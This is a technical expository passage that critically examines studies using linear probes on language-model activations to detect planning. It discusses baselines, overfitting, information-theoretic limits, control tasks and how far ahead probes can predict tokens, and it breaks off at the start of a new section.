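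Mehta and Datta (2026) show in *Plans Fade Fast* how much such a baseline matters. They studied Llama-3.1-70B as an agent carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Near the start of each task, they prompted it to write a plan. They then replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the prompt and plan removed, and compared the activations from the two versions just before each action. A larger difference means that having the prompt and plan in context had more effect on the model's current state. Across the layers they sampled, the average difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second.

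They also trained a probe to predict the size of this difference from the activations in the version with the plan. The difference depends heavily on how many steps have passed, and a linear regression could recover the step number from the activations at the layer they used with an R² of 0.978. A probe could therefore do well by using only the step number. To test this, they fitted a baseline to the step number and its square. They divided the 80 tasks into five groups and scored both predictors on tasks that they hadn't used in fitting. The probe reached an R² of 0.847 and the baseline 0.575.

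So the step number alone could account for most of the score. The activations explained 0.566 of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. Some of that may still reflect time, because the baseline used only the step number and its square, which can fit only simple curves. A separate average for each of the roughly 17 measured steps per task would have been a stricter baseline. Mehta and Datta call the result exploratory because they chose the layer using the full dataset.

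The experiment isn't strictly an offset regression, because its target is the difference between two sets of activations rather than text the model later writes. It also didn't show that the agent relied on what was measured. When the direction separating the two versions was added to the activations during new tasks, the success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%, a change well within chance.

### Fitting noise in 69 lists

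A small dataset can also produce a relationship that, unlike those from the processes described so far, would not hold up in new lists. Suppose a researcher has 69 rows and chooses 34 predictors in advance, all of them random numbers unrelated to the heights. If the researcher fits them with ordinary least squares, the expected R² on the same rows is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of rows, which is 34/68, or 0.5. With 68 predictors it is 1.

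LASSO changes this calculation in two opposing ways. It shrinks the weights, which lowers the fit, but it also uses the targets to choose among the 4,096 predictors in Llama's activations, which raises it. Among 4,096 unrelated columns of random numbers, the one that best matches 69 heights will typically have a correlation of about 0.44 with them, enough to account for 19% of their variance. If the penalty let in every column with a correlation above 0.3, about 50 unrelated columns would qualify by chance. Shrinkage offsets this by an amount that depends on the unreported scale of the activations. The figure of 0.5 therefore doesn't apply to the LASSO fits, and noise could contribute anywhere from a little to a great deal.

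Pooling all positions gives thousands of rows, but the rows aren't independent. Some activations may stay nearly constant within a list, for instance because they encode its starting height. Such a coordinate has only 69 distinct values, one per list, however many rows there are. Least squares with 34 meaningless coordinates like this would explain about half the variance between lists. With ρ at 0.6, that alone gives an R² of 0.3.

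Held-out data reveal this problem only if the researcher sets aside whole lists. Otherwise the probe can learn features that identify a list in the training rows and use them to predict its level in the test rows. With greedy decoding, lists that start at 170 and 171 may soon become identical, so even a split by list can put copies of the same text on both sides. Near-identical lists should therefore go on the same side of the split.

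Slow changes can also produce a high R² without a plan, even when there is no fixed level. Udny Yule's *Why do we sometimes get nonsense-correlations between time-series?* (1926) described how two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often seem strongly correlated over a limited period. A slowly changing activation and a slowly changing list of heights can correlate in the same way.

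Neuroscientists have debated a similar problem. Several groups had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent how valuable an animal expects each possible action to be. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein pointed out that neural firing and action values both change slowly over a session. The standard analysis found apparent value neurons even in recordings from experiments unrelated to those values. As one remedy, they proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the values from other sessions, which it could not have been representing.

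The equivalent for offset regression is to pair the activations from one list with the heights from another, position by position, and refit the regression. Repeating this with many different pairings gives a range of R² scores that arise without any link between a list and its own activations. Overfitting and shared drift still affect these scores, because both lists still change slowly and follow the same trend. A real score within this range is therefore no evidence of anything beyond overfitting and shared drift.

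A score above the range can occur without a plan. In the process with a_i and u_t, the activations record the level of their own list, so the real pairing would easily beat the swapped ones even though there is no plan. In a similar case from their supplementary tests, Mehta and Datta trained a classifier to tell early steps from later ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 1.000 with the true labels and 0.297 with shuffled labels. The shuffled test made chance an unlikely explanation, but the classifier could have been reading the step number.

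### What this leaves open in the height study

Yan and colleagues report no held-out lists and no baseline that uses earlier heights or position. They also don't report how strongly the heights correlate with each other, how many lists loop, or what R² mismatched lists would give. All the explanations above are therefore possible but untested. Ordinary autocorrelation or drift could produce the falling curve, and lists that settle at different levels or begin to repeat could produce the rising curve. Overfitting could have contributed to both.

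One of the paper's results counts against the simplest version of this criticism. At the positions of the heights, the early and middle layers mostly reflected the current height and carried little information about later ones. If the current height were a good predictor of later heights, a probe that could read it should have predicted them too. This suggests that nearby heights were only modestly correlated, at least when averaged over whole lists. The result is less informative about the last part of the lists, where R² was highest, and it doesn't rule out loops of several heights, in which the current height can predict the next one poorly.

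A baseline fitted to the lists alone, without activations, could settle much of this. At each comma, a researcher could predict the third upcoming height from the last few heights and their average, and score the predictions on lists left out of the fit. If the baseline's R² also rose to about 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen, the probe would add nothing to the case for planning. If it stayed near zero while the probe still reached 0.8 on the same held-out lists, the defence that the guesses were independent would hold, and the activations would contain information that the recent heights don't.

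Even that second result would leave room for doubt. Under greedy decoding, the text so far determines every later height, so the activations may combine earlier numbers in a way that a simple baseline misses. If the baseline predicted better, the model might still have a plan, because a plan to keep heights close to 180 would produce a list whose past heights predict its future ones very well.

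## How much of the prediction comes from what the prompt already shows?

Yan and colleagues used one prompt for all their height lists and changed only the starting number. Ordinary prompts differ in topic, format and the amount of text they request, and these surface features can affect both the activations and the later output. If a user asks for twelve tips, the activations at the end of the prompt will probably encode the number, and the response will be longer than if the user had asked for three. A probe could then predict the response's length before the model starts writing, but a person could make the same prediction from the prompt alone.

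### Why activations can't add to the text

Better measurements can't remove this problem. With the model's weights fixed, the text so far fully determines h_t, so running the same text through the model again produces the same vector. Someone who knows the text and the weights, and has unlimited computing power, therefore learns nothing more about the later output by looking at h_t. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

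I(y; h_t) ≤ I(y; text so far)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the inequality to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that the vectors BERT, an early transformer, computes for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences never produce the same vectors. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about language, not about BERT. In an offset regression, a perfect probe would likewise measure how predictable the later output is from the text so far, whether or not the model had prepared that output.

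Since greedy decoding involves no randomness, a perfect predictor would have an R² of 1. Under sampling, the random draws still to come set a ceiling:

maximum R² = Var(E[y | text so far]) / Var(y)

E[y | text so far] is the average of y over many continuations of the same text. Suppose that average response length varies across a set of prompts with a standard deviation of 60 words, and that repeated responses to the same prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 words. The variances are 3,600 and 400, so no predictor can have an expected R² above 3,600/4,000, or 0.90, on new responses.

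A researcher can estimate how well any predictor could do from the prompt alone by sampling several responses to each prompt. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues did this in *How Much is Left?* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They used a linear probe at the end of the prompt to predict the response's length in tokens, and measured the average error in tokens instead of R². When they sampled ten responses to each prompt, a response differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. A predictor that uses only the prompt can't do much better than that. Guessing the same length for every problem gave an error of 58.7 tokens. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, about 69% of the way from 58.7 down to 34.8.

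Any remaining shortfall comes from the predictor. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) splits a predictor's expected squared error into the variation that remains when the input is the same and the distance between the chosen predictor and the best possible one. A better way to read the text or the activations can shrink only the second part.

### Adding activations to what the text predicts

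The usual remedy is to fit one regression on text features alone and another on the text features and activations together, then compare their held-out scores:

gain = R²(text features + activations) − R²(text features)

In the example with a ceiling of 0.90, suppose that the number of items the user requested predicts response length with an R² of 0.81. Adding the activations raises R² by 0.04 to 0.85, which is about a fifth of the 0.19 that the requested number left unexplained. Sampling noise accounts for 0.10 of that 0.19, so no predictor could have added more than 0.09. A researcher who fitted only the activations might report an R² of 0.83 as plan strength, although most of it came from a number in the prompt.

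Subtracting the text score from the score of the activations alone can hide what the activations add. If the activations alone reached only 0.60 in this example, the difference would be −0.21, even though they add 0.04 to the text score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about probes for grammar. Activations could record the part of speech of only those words whose part of speech depends on context. They would do worse than a simple table of words and their parts of speech, because most words are unambiguous, but they would contain the information the table lacks.

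The choice of method changed one result. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, subtraction suggested that later layers gradually lose information about parts of speech. When Hewitt and colleagues instead gave both probes the model's initial word vectors, they found that only the part of this information already available from the words themselves faded, while the rest stayed available much deeper into the network.

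In a combined fit, a few text features can get lost among thousands of activations. They may then contribute less than they do alone, which makes the gain come out too low. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports combined probes that compressed both kinds of input together and scored exactly the same as the activations alone. In a ridge or LASSO fit, a researcher can reduce the risk by penalising only the weights on the activations.

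### What the gain measures

The gain in R² from adding activations depends on how much the text predictor extracts from the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for one tip for each weekday and two for each day of the weekend. A text predictor that detects only a stated total finds none. If the activations already reflect the total of nine, adding them raises R². This gain disappears if the researcher switches to a text predictor that computes the total, although the language model is the same. A text predictor that extracted all the relevant information from the prompt would leave no gain for any activation.

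The gain therefore can't measure new information. It measures what the model's computation has made easy to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea precise by limiting the observer to a class of predictors V, such as linear regressions. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when predicting Y from X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't use X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a certain fixed spread around their predictions, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. A linear probe's R² therefore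 measures linearly usable information as a share of the variance of Y.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version, since an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code, but a simple classifier would do far better with the decrypted text. The layers of a language model may similarly make the information in a prompt easier to use. In the list example, the gain of 0.04 means that the activations contain linearly readable information about the length beyond what the requested number supplies. That information could be a decision about how detailed each tip will be, or just a better representation of the topic.

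Pimentel and colleagues draw a different lesson from the data-processing inequality. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a probe shouldn't estimate mutual information. Their position is more useful for offset regression, because a very powerful probe could work out the likely response itself. Researchers prefer linear probes for the same reason. Pimentel and colleagues also accept that ease of extraction matters, but note that it had no settled definition.

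Text can also be easier to use than activations. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examined how well Qwen3-8B tracks file locks while acting as an agent. Probes on its activations identified the state of a lock with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a classifier based on word counts, a difference within the margin of error. A program that replayed the logged commands did better than both. The text contained the answer, but neither linear predictor could extract it reliably. (The target was the current state of the lock, not something the model went on to write.)

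An estimated gain can be negative, although the true gain can't be. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's vectors predicted parts of speech measurably worse in five of eleven languages than vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence that the activations add nothing, especially when the dataset is small.

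### Choosing a baseline

The meaning of a gain depends on the baseline. The table lists the common baselines, including random-label controls, which test the probe itself instead of providing another way to make the prediction.

| Baseline | What a clear advantage over it rules out | What could still explain the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and short phrases | The probe uses only which words and phrases appear | Meaning that depends on how distant parts of the prompt combine |
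| A separate text model given the same prompt | The probe uses only what that other model makes readable | The studied model understands the prompt better |
| The model's input embeddings | The probe uses only the identity of the tokens | Any use of context |
| An untrained copy of the model | Random mixing of the tokens is enough | Anything learned in training, including grammar and topic |
| Random-label controls | The probe can fit arbitrary labels equally well | Any real link between prompt and output |

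Predicting from word counts takes little compute and is often surprisingly accurate. Researchers usually weight the counts with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one text but rare across the collection. Input embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embedding at position t identifies only the token at that position, so a fair comparison for predicting later text would use the embeddings of the whole prompt.

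A more demanding baseline uses the activations of a separate language model. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) had Qwen3-4B process problems without generating anything, then used linear probes on its activations to predict the length of other models' responses. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the probes had an R² of 0.35 to 0.52. The models that wrote the responses had not yet run, so Qwen's activations could not contain their plans. If a model's own activations predict its response length with an R² of 0.5, a second model's activations may do just as well.

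The ceiling in that experiment was much higher, because between 92% and 96% of the variance in each model's response length came from differences between problems rather than between repeated responses to the same problem. The problem therefore nearly determined the length, but the probes missed most of this relationship. Other text predictors did no better on this dataset.

If a probe outperformed a baseline built on a separate model, that would be good evidence that the probe detects something specific to the model writing the response. A failure to outperform the baseline is harder to interpret, because two models may respond to a prompt in similar ways. On CodeContests, the lengths of the other models' responses explained 67% to 88% of the variance in each model's response length. If the two models also form similar plans, the baseline will capture evidence of a plan along with the surface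 features.

An untrained copy has the same architecture but random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried something close to this with ELMo, an older language model, by putting an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on the untrained network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. On finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the untrained network scored 79.9%, and the trained layers scored 89.7% and 84.5%. Training therefore contributed much more to the second task, which the trained layers' scores alone wouldn't have shown.

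### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They gave each word a fixed random tag and trained a probe to predict the tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

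Accuracy on the random-tag control depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the probes used an untrained model's activations.

Random-label controls also don't rule out surface features as an explanation. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of remaining tokens at every position in a response. The average error was 34.5 tokens with the true targets and 66.5 or 67.6 with shuffled targets, depending on the shuffling method. As with Mehta and Datta's shuffled labels, the gap makes chance an unlikely explanation but leaves others open, because shuffling breaks the link between a long, complicated problem and its long response as well as any link between a plan and its outcome.

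Shuffling labels within groups can help separate what a probe predicts from the prompt's visible features from what it predicts beyond them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the chance of success depended on the position of the hidden state, so a probe could score well by inferring the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for list lengths is to shuffle responses only among prompts that request the same number of items. The control probe can still use the requested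 number, so if the real probe does better, the advantage must come from something else.

### How much do activations add in practice?

In recent comparisons, how much of the prediction comes from the prompt's text varies widely with the behaviour being predicted. To predict response length on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression on prompt length and TF-IDF features. Its error was 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a constant guess and 42.3 for the activation probe. Simple text features therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess, and a better text model might have achieved more.

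Milios and Pal tested stronger text predictors by using the predicted lengths to choose the cheapest suitable model for each problem. At equal accuracy, choosing by activations cost 16% less than choosing by text embeddings on a set of programming problems and a set of knowledge questions, and 25% less on a set of maths problems. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, several text predictors did as well as the activations. The savings depend on the prices and abilities of the models as well as on how well the probes predict length.

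*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe at the end of the prompt predicts code correctness with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The researchers also tested probes after removing the part of each activation that prompt length predicts linearly. But length is a weak summary of a programming task. A classifier trained on the prompt's words might learn that tasks about graphs are harder than tasks about strings, and the 0.224 gap doesn't show how much better the probe would do than such a classifier.

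*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the same probes with text baselines on several targets. A probe was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Text features reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because the year in the question usually indicated the answer. Activations improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by about 3 points or less, which was within the variation between test sets. For predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer, they added 7.4 points over TF-IDF, and 9.6 among questions about later events. The paper suggests that this difference arises because a refusal is the model's own behaviour, while the correctness of an answer also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

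*Operational Proto-Introspection* measured activations 48 tokens into a response, using only responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. A probe on these activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. Basic surface features scored 0.515, barely above chance, and a TF-IDF classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. The probe's advantage was therefore 0.243 over the surface features, but only 0.118 over the TF-IDF classifier, with a 95% interval of 0.032 to 0.206. The paper concludes that, across different questions, the activations don't beat every method of predicting correctness from the visible text.

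### Prompts that match on the surface

Instead of correcting for surface features afterwards, a researcher can write prompts that share them but lead to different outputs. Consider these two prompts:

- Anna has 3 cats and Ben has 7. Write one tip for each of Anna's cats.
- Anna has 7 cats and Ben has 3. Write one tip for each of Anna's cats.

The two prompts contain exactly the same words, but the first calls for three tips and the second for seven. A predictor based on word counts must make the same prediction for both. If the researcher adds two versions that end with "Ben's cats", a linear predictor based on short phrases also fails, because "Anna has 3" and "Anna's cats" each appear equally often with short and long lists. A linear probe that predicts the length of the list on new examples of this kind must be using something the model computed by combining the two sentences. That could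 still be the model's representation of the request, even if the model has no plan for individual tips.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used a related design to test whether activations reveal what capabilities a request calls for. These are a property of the request, not of the later output, but surface cues pose the same problem. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified all three aspects of ordinary requests correctly in 94.0% of cases, compared with 86.0% for the best text baseline. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probes and 38.6% for the best text baseline. The gap widened from 8 to 22 points, so the activations held information that the text baselines did not capture. But the probes also lost more than 33 points, which suggests that much of their success on ordinary requests depended on the same cues.

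Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, went further by designing an artificial task whose inputs have almost no linear relation to the quantity they probed for. This degree of control is rarely possible with natural text.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt matches the prompts perfectly, but the activations at the end of the prompt are then identical, so a probe there can't predict which response will follow. It can compare responses only after they diverge. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, activations still carried some signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) likewise compares an agent's runs within the same task, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting hard tasks, and includes a baseline based on the length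 of the run so far. But once two responses have diverged, their text also differs, so a text baseline needs access to everything the model has written up to that point.

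## How many tokens ahead can activations predict in ordinary text?

In ordinary text, linear probes can predict individual tokens only a few positions ahead. Accuracy drops steeply after the next token. In a test on three model families, the probes did no better at an offset of 8 than guessing from token frequencies. In the height lists, R² at the same offset reached about 0.8 or higher. Accuracy and R² measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from lists of numbers to prose.

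### Four ways to read later tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the method to ordinary text to test how much information a single vector h_t contains about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 28 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. They sampled 100,000 token positions for training and 1,000 for testing from the Pile, the 825 GB text collection on which GPT-J was trained. The target was the token GPT-J itself would output, which could differ from the one in the original text.

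"Future Lens" compares four ways of reading the hidden state h_t, separately at each layer. For example, GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and h_t is the hidden state at "in".

- **Linear map to a later hidden state.** A linear regression predicts the vector that GPT-J will have after its final layer at a later position, and GPT-J's own output step converts that vector into a token. To predict "York", the map aims for the final vector at "New".
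- **Linear map to the vocabulary.** A linear regression gives a score to each of the 50,400 tokens directly.
- **Fixed prompt.** The researchers run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the vector at its last position with the one from "in". If GPT-J then writes "New York City", the transplanted vector must have carried that information.
- **Learned prompt.** The procedure is the same, but ten trained vectors take the place of the worded prompt. The researchers adjust these vectors, and nothing else, until GPT-J reproduces its original output as closely as possible.

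Both transplants alter activations and use GPT-J's later layers as a decoder, but they don't test whether GPT-J uses the information when it continues the original text.

Pal and colleagues give the next token offset N = 0, so k = N + 1. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer.

| Readout | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
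| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

High scores at k = 1 are nearly automatic because GPT-J computes its next token from the final-layer vector. The vocabulary map still missed 14% of these tokens, so a linear probe can make many errors even when the vector fully determines the answer. The map has over 200 million weights to learn from 100,000 examples, and many tokens will have appeared rarely or never in those examples. The hidden-state map avoids most of this problem by reusing GPT-J's output step.

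The baseline at k = 2 is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. Pal and colleagues built theirs from counts in 900,000 Pile documents, and it scored 20.1%. They don't state which token it was given, but the natural reading is that its input was token t+1 and it predicted t+2. A linear map could do much the same by decoding the next token from h_t and choosing the token that most often follows it. Only about 9 points of the map's 29.2% would then be evidence that h_t holds any more information about token t+2.

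The paper reports no baseline for k = 3 or k = 4. Punctuation made up 19% of GPT-J's outputs at k = 4, so a probe that often guessed a comma or a full stop would get some right without any information about the sentence.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, token t+2, as in the "An astronomer" example. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a Future Lens map at the position where a model makes this choice. In late layers, the map could predict that word.

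### Why the learned prompt's accuracy stays flat

The linear maps' accuracy declines with distance, while the learned prompt's stays between 44% and 48%. But the transplant methods received the intervening tokens. To test k = 3 in the example, the researchers put "New York" after the transplanted vector and checked whether GPT-J's next token was "City". GPT-J might well continue "New York" with "City" whatever vector came before it, whereas the linear maps had to predict "City" from the vector at "in" alone. The learned prompt's steady accuracy therefore doesn't establish that h_t holds several future tokens about equally well and that linear maps just can't read them.

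The fixed prompt's scores show how much this help can matter, rising from 20.8% at k = 2, about the same as the bigram model, to 36.5% at k = 4. This is probably because three supplied tokens are a better guide to the next token than one, not because h_t holds more readable information about distant tokens than about near ones. The learned prompt's curve could be flat because the same gain offsets a loss of information from h_t. Running the same prompts with a vector from an unrelated text would separate the two effects, but Pal and colleagues don't report this control.

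The learned prompt's 48.4% at k = 2 is stronger evidence, since GPT-J received only one intervening token and the bigram model got 20.1%. But this result doesn't show that the information was linearly readable. The learned prompt worked best with vectors from around layer 14, whereas next-token accuracy peaked at the last layer. The layer 14 vectors then passed through the other 14 layers of GPT-J, which could compute a later token from clues in the vector.

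### Phrases, names and easy positions

Common phrases and names can make several tokens predictable at once. After "Marty McFly from", a vector in one of GPT-J's late layers yielded "Back to the Future". Once the model has identified the film, it can predict all four tokens of the title, and predicting the fourth requires no more foresight than predicting the first. The same applies to a word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

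Suppose, for example, that a text consists entirely of fixed four-token phrases, and nothing predicts which phrase will come next. From a random position, the next token (k = 1) belongs to the current phrase three times in four. The token at k = 2 belongs to it half the time, the token at k = 3 a quarter of the time, and the token at k = 4 never. Apart from lucky guesses, a probe that recognises phrases would therefore score about 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, a declining curve, even though the model would only be recalling phrases it had already begun.

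To simplify their analysis, Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text. In the four-token example, this would exclude the last position of every phrase, because the model can't guess how the next phrase begins. Accuracy on the remaining positions would be 100% at k = 1, 67% at k = 2 and 33% at k = 3. This sampling probably also makes the scores in *Future Lens* too high for ordinary text, but we can't tell by how much without results from the excluded positions.

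Other results suggest that predictable tokens come in runs. The learned prompt's accuracy at k = 2 rose from 26% where GPT-J's confidence about the next token was below 30% to 95% where its confidence was above 90%. Xie and Zhou (2026) observed in *CLP* that when small networks predict several later tokens from a frozen model's activations, their correct predictions tend to be consecutive.

*AdaMTP* (2026) provides indirect evidence from training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.68 on school-level maths problems after training to predict six tokens at once, compared with 11.30 after ordinary next-token training. When training left out predictions that crossed a point of high uncertainty in the text, the model did better than with next-token training at every number of tokens tested, with a best score of 13.12 at four. These results are consistent with text being made of predictable chunks separated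 by points that are hard to predict, but the scores measure maths ability, not token prediction.

Names alone can't explain the Future Lens results. On multi-token names, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at k = 2, 3 and 4, slightly below its scores on all positions. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is broadly present. That information could still come largely from ordinary phrases, such as "as well as", which are far more common than names. GPT-J may also have seen the test passages in training and memorised some of them.

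### Where linear probes reach the frequency baseline

Ma and Rui tested general text as a control for their rhyming experiments, without selecting positions where the model had been right. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile under greedy decoding. At each layer, they trained linear probes on 1,000 of the sequences to predict the generated token k places ahead, with k counted as it is here. They tested the probes on the other 200 sequences, which contained about 21,000 test positions. They counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five predictions, and compared the results with a unigram baseline, which uses only how often each token occurs in the continuations.

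Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer of any of the three models. The pattern was the same when Ma and Rui counted only the probe's first guess.

Together with the *Future Lens* results, this puts the usual range of a linear probe at fewer than eight tokens, or about six English words. Most of the signal is at shorter offsets. Even on favourable positions, the linear maps in *Future Lens* were right less than a third of the time at k = 2 and about a sixth of the time at k = 4. The range depends on the text as well as the probe. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came 8 tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes did at k = 8.

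Eight tokens isn't a hard limit, however. Ma and Rui's probes map directly to the vocabulary, like the Future Lens readout that missed 14% of tokens at k = 1. If their training sequences were about as long as their test sequences, the probes had roughly 105,000 training examples for vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so many of those tokens never appeared as targets. Counting only the five best guesses may also hide weak signals. A text about chemistry makes "acid" more likely eight tokens ahead, but the five most likely tokens may still be commas, full stops and words like "the".

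Larger datasets might therefore reveal information further ahead. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at every offset from 1 to 20, with up to 2 million positions for each. The probes read the final layer of models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained from scratch on educational web pages. Some models learned only to predict the next token, while others also learned to predict later tokens or later hidden states.

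The models with the extra training generally gave better predictions beyond k = 1 but often made worse next-token predictions. The text was therefore more predictable than linear probes on the ordinary models could show. One of the specially trained models did best at offsets 2 to 5 but fell below the ordinary model from k = 12 onwards. If neither model's activations held information about such distant tokens, the two sets of probes should have scored about the same, so the difference hints that the ordinary model's activations hold some information about tokens 12 or more positions ahead.

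This is weak evidence about specific tokens, because Czinczoll and colleagues compared the models with one another rather than with a frequency baseline. They also split the data by position rather than by document, so the probes may have learned to recognise documents and the words that recur in them.

### What frozen models can predict with more computation

Much of the newer work on frozen models, whose weights stay fixed, aims to speed up text generation by guessing several tokens at once. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, compared two ways to predict the token at k = 2. One works it out from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities:

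P(x_(t+2) | text) = Σ_y P(y | text) · P(x_(t+2) | text, y)

The sum runs over every candidate y for the next token. Suppose that after "is located in" a model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Manhattan" 0.4. After "New", it gives "York" a probability of 0.9, and after "Manhattan", it gives a comma 0.5. Two tokens ahead, "York" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the comma 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The calculation requires a separate run of the model for each candidate, so it measures what the model can compute, not what h_t already contains.

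The other method used trained heads, small networks that make predictions from the model's activations. Each head was an extra copy of the last transformer layer, which is much more powerful than a linear probe and can attend to all earlier positions. The table gives the share of tokens that were among the five best guesses, for four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on German-to-English translation.

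| Pythia model | Head, k = 1 | Head, k = 2 | Sum over next tokens, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 79.8% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| 1 billion | 81.6% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 84.5% | 57.3% | 76.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 85.6% | 60.7% | 77.7% |

The sum beat the heads by 14 to 19 points at k = 2. Some of this advantage may come from fine-tuning, because Mehra and colleagues adapted the models to translation before computing the sum but not before training the heads. That adaptation raised next-token accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They suggest that the models specialise in predicting the next token well before the last layer and discard information that would help predict later ones. Adjusting the model along with the heads helped, but the best result at k = 2 was only 66.7%.

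These percentages would be lower for most prose, because the German sentence largely determines the English one and a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the five best guesses. Xie and Zhou tested heads on frozen Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using encyclopedia text. They report 18% accuracy for predicting one token beyond the next and 14% for predicting two beyond. But elsewhere they report 58% for a longer horizon, which is hard to reconcile with that decline, so their figures are a poor guide to the true accuracy.

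Frozen models can also guess later tokens without trained heads. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) added placeholder tokens to the end of prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each placeholder started as the average of the prompt's token embeddings, and the model's output at that position was its guess for a later token. The model then checked the guesses and kept only exact matches. They report how many tokens the model accepted per call, which doesn't give the accuracy at each offset. A placeholder also passes through every layer and can attend to the whole prompt, so the model may compute the later token there without having stored it in h_t.

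*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the claim that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Its method trains the model to use placeholder tokens, which may teach it to make predictions it could not make before, so the same caution applies.

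## Can activations predict the length, topic or answer of a whole response?

A probe that can't predict the token eight places ahead may still predict a response's length, topic or answer. Several groups report predicting such properties from activations before the model has written anything. These results may not be evidence of planning over hundreds of tokens, because the prompt often reveals the same properties. A later study included tasks where the prompt doesn't reveal them, and it found much less evidence of foresight.

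### From one token to the whole response

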